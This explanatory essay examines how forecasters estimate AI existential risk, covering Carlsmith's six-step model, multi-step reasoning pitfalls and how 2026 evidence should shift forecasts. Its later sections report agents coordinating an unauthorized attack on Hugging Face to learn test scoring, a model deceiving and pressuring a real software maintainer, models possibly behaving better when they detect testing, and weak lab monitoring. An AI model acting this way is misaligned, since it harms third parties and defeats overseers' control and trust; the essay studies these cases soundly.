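Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

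| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
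| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith counts any event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, so step 6 could come true with billions of people still alive. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The damage in step 4 is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to happen first and serve as warnings, which is one of the main reasons he doesn't give that step a higher probability. His probability for step 5 is lower still because even a trillion-dollar disaster is far less severe than all of humanity losing control.

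Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. Entering pessimistic and optimistic values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report still lists the original six inputs. Modest increases in those inputs are enough to double the total. If each of the first five probabilities rises by a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, the product reaches 10%.

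### What other people gave for the same steps

Open Philanthropy asked researchers to review the report. Twelve of them published reviews with overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half of the estimates were 2% or lower. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters the same questions. The table shows the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 alongside some of the reviewers' answers.

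| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
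| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad, a philosopher, thought APS systems more likely to become possible than Carlsmith did. Most of the gap between their totals comes from two later steps, where Thorstad's estimates are far lower than Carlsmith's: 400 times lower at step 3 and 80 times lower at step 5. A reader who wants to know why Thorstad isn't worried can focus on those two steps.

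No single step explains Kokotajlo's high estimate. Each of his six probabilities is less than two and a half times Carlsmith's, but they multiply to 44%, more than eight times Carlsmith's 5%. Several ordinary disagreements in the same direction are enough to produce that gap. Kokotajlo then gave an even higher overall figure of 65%, partly because he distrusts what multiplying many steps does to an estimate.

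The superforecasters were more skeptical about the damage AI would do than about AI progress. Their first three medians multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, so they thought it quite likely that people would be able and tempted to deploy dangerous systems. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, because they expected people to prevent the damage or contain it. Many also doubted that humanity permanently losing power would count as a catastrophe. That is partly a question of values, so a good forecasting record is less relevant to it.

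Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer to the overall question was 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the product of the medians needn't equal the overall median, but a reader could quote either number from the same exercise.

### What must go wrong, or what must go right

Carlsmith's six steps must all happen for the catastrophe he describes to occur. Some people who are more worried instead list what has to go right to avoid catastrophe.

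Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about six independent steps gives each a 50% chance of going right. If catastrophe requires all six to go wrong, its probability is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If survival requires all six to go right, the same estimates give survival a 1.6% chance and catastrophe 98.4%.

Default-success reasoning lists what must go wrong for AI to cause extinction, while default-failure reasoning lists what must go right for humanity to survive. This difference explains why appeals to humility don't persuade people in this debate. A skeptic tells a concerned forecaster to be less certain about what AI will do, expecting the forecaster's estimate of extinction to fall. But if survival depends on many things going right, being less certain about each of them raises the estimate.

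The clearest default-failure argument is in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several failures is enough for ruin. Soares argues that to avoid ruin, developers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, their organizations have to work well enough to use the solution, and the world needs a strategy that stops anyone else from building a system that destroys it. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

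Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a milder version of the same complaint. He thought that asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe biases people toward low estimates, since avoiding disaster with one AI system doesn't mean avoiding it with the next. He thought people should instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is very unlikely.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the "Anna Karenina principle" to argue that there is only one way to specify the right goals for an AI and many ways to get them wrong. But counting possible goals or possible failures is weak evidence of how likely failure is. An airliner can crash in thousands of ways, yet almost every flight lands safely. Growiec and Prettner also share Yudkowsky and Soares's view that there will be no second try, and their case depends more on that view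 than on the number of ways to fail.

Lists of what must go right to avoid catastrophe can also leave out steps that the catastrophe requires. One reader objected that Soares never stated a premise he treated as nearly certain, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. The superforecasters gave step 5 in the table, the closest match to this premise, a 5% chance. Soares also concedes that some items on his list could substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution would make global coordination less important. The probabilities of such alternatives shouldn't be multiplied as though people needed all of them.

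### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has warned against the skeptics' version since long before this argument about AI reached the public. In 2016 he named it the "multiple-stage fallacy" and illustrated it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each one 50%, the same calculation that produced 1.6% above.

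By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six steps. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination. Each success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so the later probabilities should have been higher than the early ones.

Yudkowsky argues that three habits make these multi-step estimates too low. When people judge a later step, they don't take into account that the earlier ones have happened, or they adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than living through one. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near zero or 100%, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that someone could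 add ten trivial conditions to the list, such as the laws of physics not destroying the universe first. A forecaster who refuses to go above 99% on any of them would cut the estimate by about a tenth.

Cutting an estimate by a tenth hardly matters when estimates differ so widely, but caution about the real steps can distort it more. Soares, reviewing Carlsmith's report, insisted on three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. If he had accepted six steps and given 95% to each one after the first, he would have reached about 66%.

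Silver's mistake isn't strong evidence against the method, since an event with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Another reader remembered the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the research program that first identified superforecasters, using the approach all the time.

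Breaking a claim into steps is valid in itself, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. The useful part of Yudkowsky's warning is about conditioning, which is hard even for people who know they should do it. To estimate step 5 properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world that has already handled AI badly, in which companies deployed power-seeking systems, ignored or missed the early warnings, and let the systems do a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who would give step 5 the same probability without knowing about these events probably hasn't conditioned on them.

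Carlsmith discusses all three problems. As a test, he merged the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, though he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also points out that a short list can hide steps that all have to happen.

### Whether long arguments deserve any trust

Many skeptics object more fundamentally that arguments with several steps are a poor guide to the future, however carefully someone multiplies the probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this attitude separated the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants gave such arguments some weight, while the skeptics mostly doubted that they were useful for forecasting. Carlsmith partly sympathizes with the skeptics. His own story feels to him like "a very specific way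 things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type generally turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed.

This is a sensible doubt, and a forecaster can put a number on it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the whole argument describes the world correctly, and that if it does, the risk is 25%. Suppose also that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is wrong. The estimate is then

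20% × 25% + 80% × 0.1% = 5.08%

Distrusting the argument has cut the risk to a fifth of what it was. To get down to 0.12%, the skeptics' final median, the forecaster would have to give the argument less than one chance in a thousand of being right. A general suspicion of long arguments doesn't seem enough to justify a probability that low. The skeptic can fairly reply that the 25% came from the same kind of reasoning and should be discounted too, but they would then need specific objections to the steps.

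The suspicion also applies to reassuring arguments. The claim that companies will notice the problem, regulators will respond, and rival systems will keep one another in check is a chain of predictions about an unfamiliar future. Silver's forecast was a six-step argument that something dramatic would not happen.

### Steps that share a cause

The contrast between 1.6% and 98.4% depends on the steps being independent, and they almost certainly aren't. The competence of governments and companies affects how well people solve the technical problem, respond to warnings and cooperate across borders.

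Suppose again that each of six steps has a 50% chance of going wrong, but that this is an average over two possible worlds. Each step has a 10% chance of going wrong in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. The forecaster thinks both worlds are equally likely.

| How the steps are related | Catastrophe needs all six to go wrong | Catastrophe needs only one to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
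| Independent | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Competent or incompetent world | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| All six always turn out the same way | 50% | 50% |

Mistakenly treating related steps as independent can produce an estimate near zero or one near 100%. Accounting for the steps' shared cause moves both estimates toward the middle.

Soares agrees that humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of solving each problem, but he remains pessimistic because he thinks he already knows which world we live in. He points to the American government's response to COVID as evidence that a warning doesn't reliably make institutions competent. If the forecaster in the example gives the competent world only a 5% chance, and one failure is enough for catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 97%. Skeptics who expect people to react to the danger would give the competent world a much higher chance.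 The six disagreements are now mostly one disagreement about how well people will respond.

The order of the steps also matters. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) criticizes the article *AI Survival Stories* for treating humanity's protections as layers of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no reason to favor any outcome should assign a higher probability to doom than first seems right.

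Two ways of representing ignorance about four layers of protection give different probabilities of doom. Giving each layer a 50% chance of failing makes the probability about 6%. But if the layers come into play one after another, there are five possible endings, because any one of the four could be the one that saves humanity, or all four could fail. Treating those endings as equally likely makes the probability 20%, and neither approach is obviously right.

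### Routes that the list leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but he doesn't include people deliberately using AI to do harm.

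Two routes that each have a 5% chance give a combined risk of 9.75% if they are independent, but they may not be. One anonymous reviewer complained that the report neglects connections between misuse and loss of control, since a disaster caused by people misusing AI might also warn everyone about the danger of losing control of it. Precautions can also link the routes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies guards against some dangers but makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for those dangers because of such restrictions should consider raising the estimate for a seizure of power.

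There are also overlooked ways humanity could survive. People might get the benefits of advanced AI without building the kind of system that needs aligning, or AI progress might stall. Soares thinks there is a small chance of avoiding the alignment problem altogether.

### When every step is uncertain

So far each step has had a single probability, but most people would give a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also published under the name Froolow, Bates argued that accounting for those ranges makes a low risk much more likely than people assume.

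Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer then picked one person's answer to the first step at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied them together. It did this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

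Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The results tend to be low because a high answer to one step can't make up for a very low answer to another. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product is 1.3%.

Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. The ordinary average is the right one for a single forecaster deciding what to believe. Suppose you win a game only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other comes from a factory where half the coins land heads 2% of the time and the other half land heads 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so before you know which coin you have, it is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 9%, and anyone who bet using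 that figure would turn down good bets.

If the steps are independent, being uncertain about them doesn't change the overall probability, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Uncertainty changes only how the possible answers are spread around that average.

Other critics objected to mixing different people's answers. One imagined a forecaster who gives each of six steps 10% and another who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a computer picks each step's answer at random from one or the other, the average result is 2.6%, because most of the combinations are ones that neither person believes. Real forecasters also tend to be optimistic or pessimistic across several steps. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.65% to 17.3%. Although this nearly doubled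 the estimated risk, Bates thought that a difference of this size didn't undermine the approach, given how widely the estimates varied.

The results also depend on listing things that must go wrong. The same procedure applied to a list like Soares's, of things that must go right, would produce mostly low probabilities of survival, and someone could conclude that we probably live in a very dangerous world.

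A forecaster's 10% might mean that the risk is probably close to zero but could be enormous, or that it is about 10% however AI develops. Bates rightly points out that research is much more valuable in the first case, because it could show whether the risk is tiny or enormous.

### Checking a calculation

Most of these mistakes leave traces that a reader can look for, in someone else's calculation or their own.

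1. Ask of each step whether the outcome could happen without it. If it could, the step is too narrow, or the calculation needs another route.
2. Before estimating a later step, write a sentence explaining how the earlier ones came true. The estimate should fit the world in that sentence.
3. Look for a cause that several steps share, such as competent governments. Do the calculation once assuming that the cause is favorable and once assuming that it isn't, then average the two results according to how likely each assumption is.
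4. Merge some steps and split others. If the answer changes a lot, the length of the list is doing some of the work.
5. Estimate the whole claim directly and compare. Kokotajlo's 65% and his product of 44% can't both be his estimate of the same thing, so he had to decide which to trust or find the route that the six steps had missed.
6. Do it in both directions, by listing what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe and then, separately, what would have to go right for survival. The two results should add up to 100%. If they come to 5% and 20%, then 75% is missing, and at least one list treats something as essential that isn't. Carlsmith turned his own argument around by subtracting each probability from 100%, which guarantees a matching answer of 95% but can't reveal this problem. A better test is to have someone who disagrees write the second list.

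## Changing the estimate as evidence arrives

New evidence can push the estimates of concerned and skeptical forecasters apart for a long time, even if the forecasters agree exactly on how strong it is, though many people expect it to bring the two groups together eventually.

### Why shared evidence can widen the gap

In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned forecasters' was 20%. Suppose one forecaster at each median sees alarming evidence, and both agree that it is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies both forecasters' odds by ten, which raises the skeptic's estimate to about 1.2% and the concerned forecaster's to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

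| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 58 | 6.5% | 94% | 87 |
| 208 | 20% | 98% | 78 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

Reassuring evidence closes the gap in percentage points much faster than alarming evidence does, because the concerned forecaster's probability is higher and can drop by more points. The two forecasters' odds still differ by a factor of 208 in every row. The gap in percentage points matters for choosing a policy, since the expected deaths from a risk are proportional to its probability.

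Consistency also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%. While talking to another participant, one skeptic in the adversarial collaboration was asked how likely their forecast was to change over the next seven years. The skeptic guessed about 50% and said any change would almost certainly be upward, then realized that the forecast must already be too low and raised it from one in a hundred million to one in ten million.

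### Searching for questions that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate event, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculated the forecast each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

They scored the questions by value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. Their example is an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The score compares each new forecast, *p*, with the old one, *q*:

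D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's question scores 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. A question that revealed with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so hers achieves about 2% of the maximum. The concerned group's best questions have similar scores.

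Each group's top question was whether people whose reasoning they already trusted would change their minds, but the two groups' lists otherwise had little in common. The concerned participants would learn most from a war between major powers, a theoretical solution to alignment, and evaluators' findings about AI's ability to survive on its own. The skeptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive system because it sought power. *Conditional Trees*, a companion project by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions, and scored them the same way.

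Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would learn nothing from the American economy growing by more than 4% a year, from a law requiring tests before AI systems are released, or from four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. One concerned participant thought such examples wouldn't be hard to produce. People can't learn much from an event that is about equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous.

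A very alarming event can also have a low value of information if people think it is very unlikely. The skeptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but they gave those disasters only about a 0.25% chance. A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful people accepted would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%, but it wouldn't change the median skeptic's forecast. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance.

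### One point out of twenty-three

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two particular people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer. The researchers measured disagreement by how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. This equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between their odds. The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the question resolves. It is negative if the answer is likely to increase their disagreement.

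The best question by this measure asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Pairing each of the 11 people on one side with each of the 11 on the other gave 121 pairs. For 49 of them, this question was expected to produce the most agreement of any resolving by 2030. The researchers worked through the result for a typical pair, whom they called Blake and Yael.

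| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues gave the finding a 22.17% chance, a compromise between Blake's figure and Yael's, and reported that the gap would shrink to 21.48 points on average. Weighting the rounded gaps in the table gives about 21.7. The difference seems to arise because they calculated a 5.35% reduction in their logarithmic measure, then applied it to the 22.7-point gap, which gives 21.48. By either calculation, learning the answer to the best available question would narrow the 23-point disagreement by about one point on average.

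Even that point depends on the compromise. Blake's forecast barely moves, and Yael's two possible forecasts must average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's own probabilities, so the expected gap doesn't shrink at all if Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive finding is right. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap shrinks to about 20.9 points. The two can expect to move closer only if Yael is overestimating the chance of a positive finding, and such a finding would leave them further apart than before.

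The forecasts also imply likelihood ratios. Yael's forecasts imply that the finding is about 1.5 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, and Blake's imply a ratio of only about 1.1. Blake isn't typical of the skeptics here, since their median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a ratio of about ten. Skeptics who distrust theoretical arguments were prepared to take a demonstration seriously, but the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

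The concerned participants disagreed on whether the finding would raise or lower their estimates. One would add ten percentage points because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Another would be slightly less worried, because evaluators good enough to catch these abilities by 2030 would offer some protection. A skeptic, James, argued that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery would make people strengthen their safeguards.

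Forecasts like these are unstable. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating disasters, their median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, so the disasters went from being a reason to raise their forecast to a reason to lower it slightly. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People were also poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet within weeks several had lowered them because governments were taking notice.

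Participants may also have been imagining different events. When asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, someone who expects danger may picture a system holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a program that only technically meets the definition. If so, some of their disagreement about how to react would disappear once they saw the same event.

### Checking the questions against 2026

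More than three years later, some of these questions can be compared with what has happened. The table gives the groups' median answers from 2023, when their overall medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / skeptics) | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Happened, though an expert panel has the formal say |
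| AI, unasked, writes software better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | AI does much of the work, under supervision |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | Known incidents are far smaller |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Open |

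The list of mathematics problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

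The question counts an AI as responsible if people identified "key pieces of a solution" by prompting it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which seems to be enough. OpenAI's solution in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is also on the prize list, strengthens the case.

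Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the skeptics came slightly closer. But judging by what they said in 2023, it should hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe. The median skeptic's forecast would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant's would be 20% instead of about 24%. The ten-minute format gave participants little time to explain their answers, so it isn't clear why the concerned group's figure would fall. One possible reason is that an AI this good at proofs might also help solve alignment.

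Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A concerned forecaster can point out that people on both sides underestimated how soon AI would outdo the best human mathematicians, and may be underestimating other abilities too. A skeptic can answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check every attempt, whereas nobody can rehearse taking over a country. The proof should mostly affect people whose low estimates rely on slow progress. It has less effect on the estimate of a skeptic who already expected very capable AI this century but doubts that it would want to harm anyone.

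The question about AI writing AI combines an ability with an act of disobedience. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People had asked for that work and supervised it, so it doesn't meet the question's wording. A skeptic can say that the disobedience is what would make such work dangerous, and that it is still missing. A concerned forecaster can reply that AI could speed up its own development just as much with permission, and that faster work is harder to supervise. The evidence should shorten forecasts of when much more capable AI will arrive, but it is little help in predicting what goals such AI will have.

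### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more direct evidence about behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorized message board. The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and a colleague from METR, with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

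OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

To a concerned forecaster, this looks like a small version of what the theory predicts. The agents had an ordinary goal, doing well on a test, and they sought access they hadn't been given because it would help them do that. They also cooperated in breaking their developer's rules. That counts against the hope that many AI systems will keep each other in check, at least when they come from the same company.

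On a skeptical reading, the incident resembles an industrial accident that companies can learn from. OpenAI was testing these agents' ability to hack, so hacking was the behavior most likely to go wrong. Trying to find out how a test is graded is very different from trying to rule or survive. People discovered the attack, and outside investigators could study the agents' reasoning afterward.

Both readings fit the facts, so the incident is only modest evidence about extinction. It is stronger evidence about whether people can reliably limit what an AI has access to, because the isolation was such a limit and it failed. Skeptics therefore have good reason to raise their estimates if they rely on such limits, but little reason if they rely on the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

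The break-in doesn't settle the question about evaluators, because the wording requires an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown as well as coordinate an attack. It comes closer to another question from 2023, about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power. That question counts hacking on the AI's own initiative as power-seeking. But a developer would also have to act against the system itself, and ending a test might not be enough.

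### The British test and METR's risk review

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a second case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test that July, an Anthropic model targeted a real software project and used deception to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It then replayed the situation under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't reduce how often it attacked, although the same model, when asked separately, often judged that attacking would be harmful.

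This is evidence about whether AI systems that have learned human values from human writing also act on them. The model could recognize the harm but went ahead anyway, which supports the concerned view that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A skeptic can point out that the testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result shows how the model behaves without protections that ordinary users can't remove.

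Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. If the models have improved, that is good evidence that developers can find and fix a fault. But they may have behaved better because they recognized the test, which would support the old worry that an AI will behave well only while people are watching. The replays can't fully separate the two explanations, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the lower attack rate alone as reassuring.

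In October 2026, METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

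A skeptic can take some comfort from this, because outsiders who had seen confidential evidence and had every reason to look for problems still judged the risk low. Their judgment also makes it less likely that METR already believes these models can replicate, support themselves and escape shutdown. A concerned forecaster would be alarmed by METR's reason, because the models' lack of ability is the one protection that AI companies are working to remove.

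Which reading matters more depends on the forecast's deadline. The review is a good reason to lower an estimate for the next year or so, such as Paul Christiano's 4% chance of losing control of AI. It matters much less for a forecast for 2100, which depends mostly on systems that don't exist yet. After reading it, a forecaster could lower the first estimate and raise the second without contradiction.

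### How much an incident should count

To turn an incident into a likelihood ratio, a forecaster has to estimate how probable it was if AI is heading toward catastrophe and how probable it was if AI isn't. Suppose someone puts the chance of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in happening by now at 60% in the first case and 30% in the second. The ratio is two, which raises an estimate of 20% to 33% and one of 0.12% to 0.24%. Someone else might put the chances at 50% and 40%, since companies test thousands of agents and some will misbehave in either case. The ratio is then only 1.25, which raises 0.12% to 0.15%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a skeptic's estimate can reasonably change very little after a dramatic event.

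People who expected an incident should also change their estimates less than people who didn't. If a concerned forecaster at 20% was already 90% sure that something like this would happen, the event can raise their estimate to at most about 22%, because their 20% already took that expectation into account. It would be inconsistent for them to say the break-in was exactly what they had predicted and then double their estimate because of it.

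The most tempting mistake is to count related incidents as independent evidence. Five independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would have a combined ratio of 32, which would raise an estimate of 0.12% to 3.7% and an estimate of 20% to 89%. But the incidents of 2026 involved similar models, trained in similar ways to finish difficult tasks. If that training causes agents to cut corners, the first incident reveals the problem and the later ones mostly confirm it. Reassuring evidence can be overcounted in the same way. A thousand uneventful weeks of a model answering emails are only weak evidence of how it would behave if it controlled a power grid.

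Testers design tests to provoke misbehavior and publish the striking results, so a list of incidents exaggerates how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use. The list can also leave out misconduct that an AI hid well from its developers. A forecaster can't correct for either effect precisely, but should at least consider how many tests and tasks produced the cases on the list. It also helps to write down, before a result arrives, how far each possible outcome would move the estimate. Otherwise a forecaster can easily decide afterward that the result supports what they already thought.

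### How forecasts moved between 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how forecasters in its LEAP survey responded to a year of evidence. It repeats a question from the summer of 2025 about how large an effect AI will have on society by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

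| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, mainly because the superforecasters moved more. In 2025 they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

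The same survey contains a small test of how well people keep up with AI progress. Panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the expert and superforecaster medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasters were right that the record would double, but most of the progress they had predicted for eight months took less than three weeks to appear.

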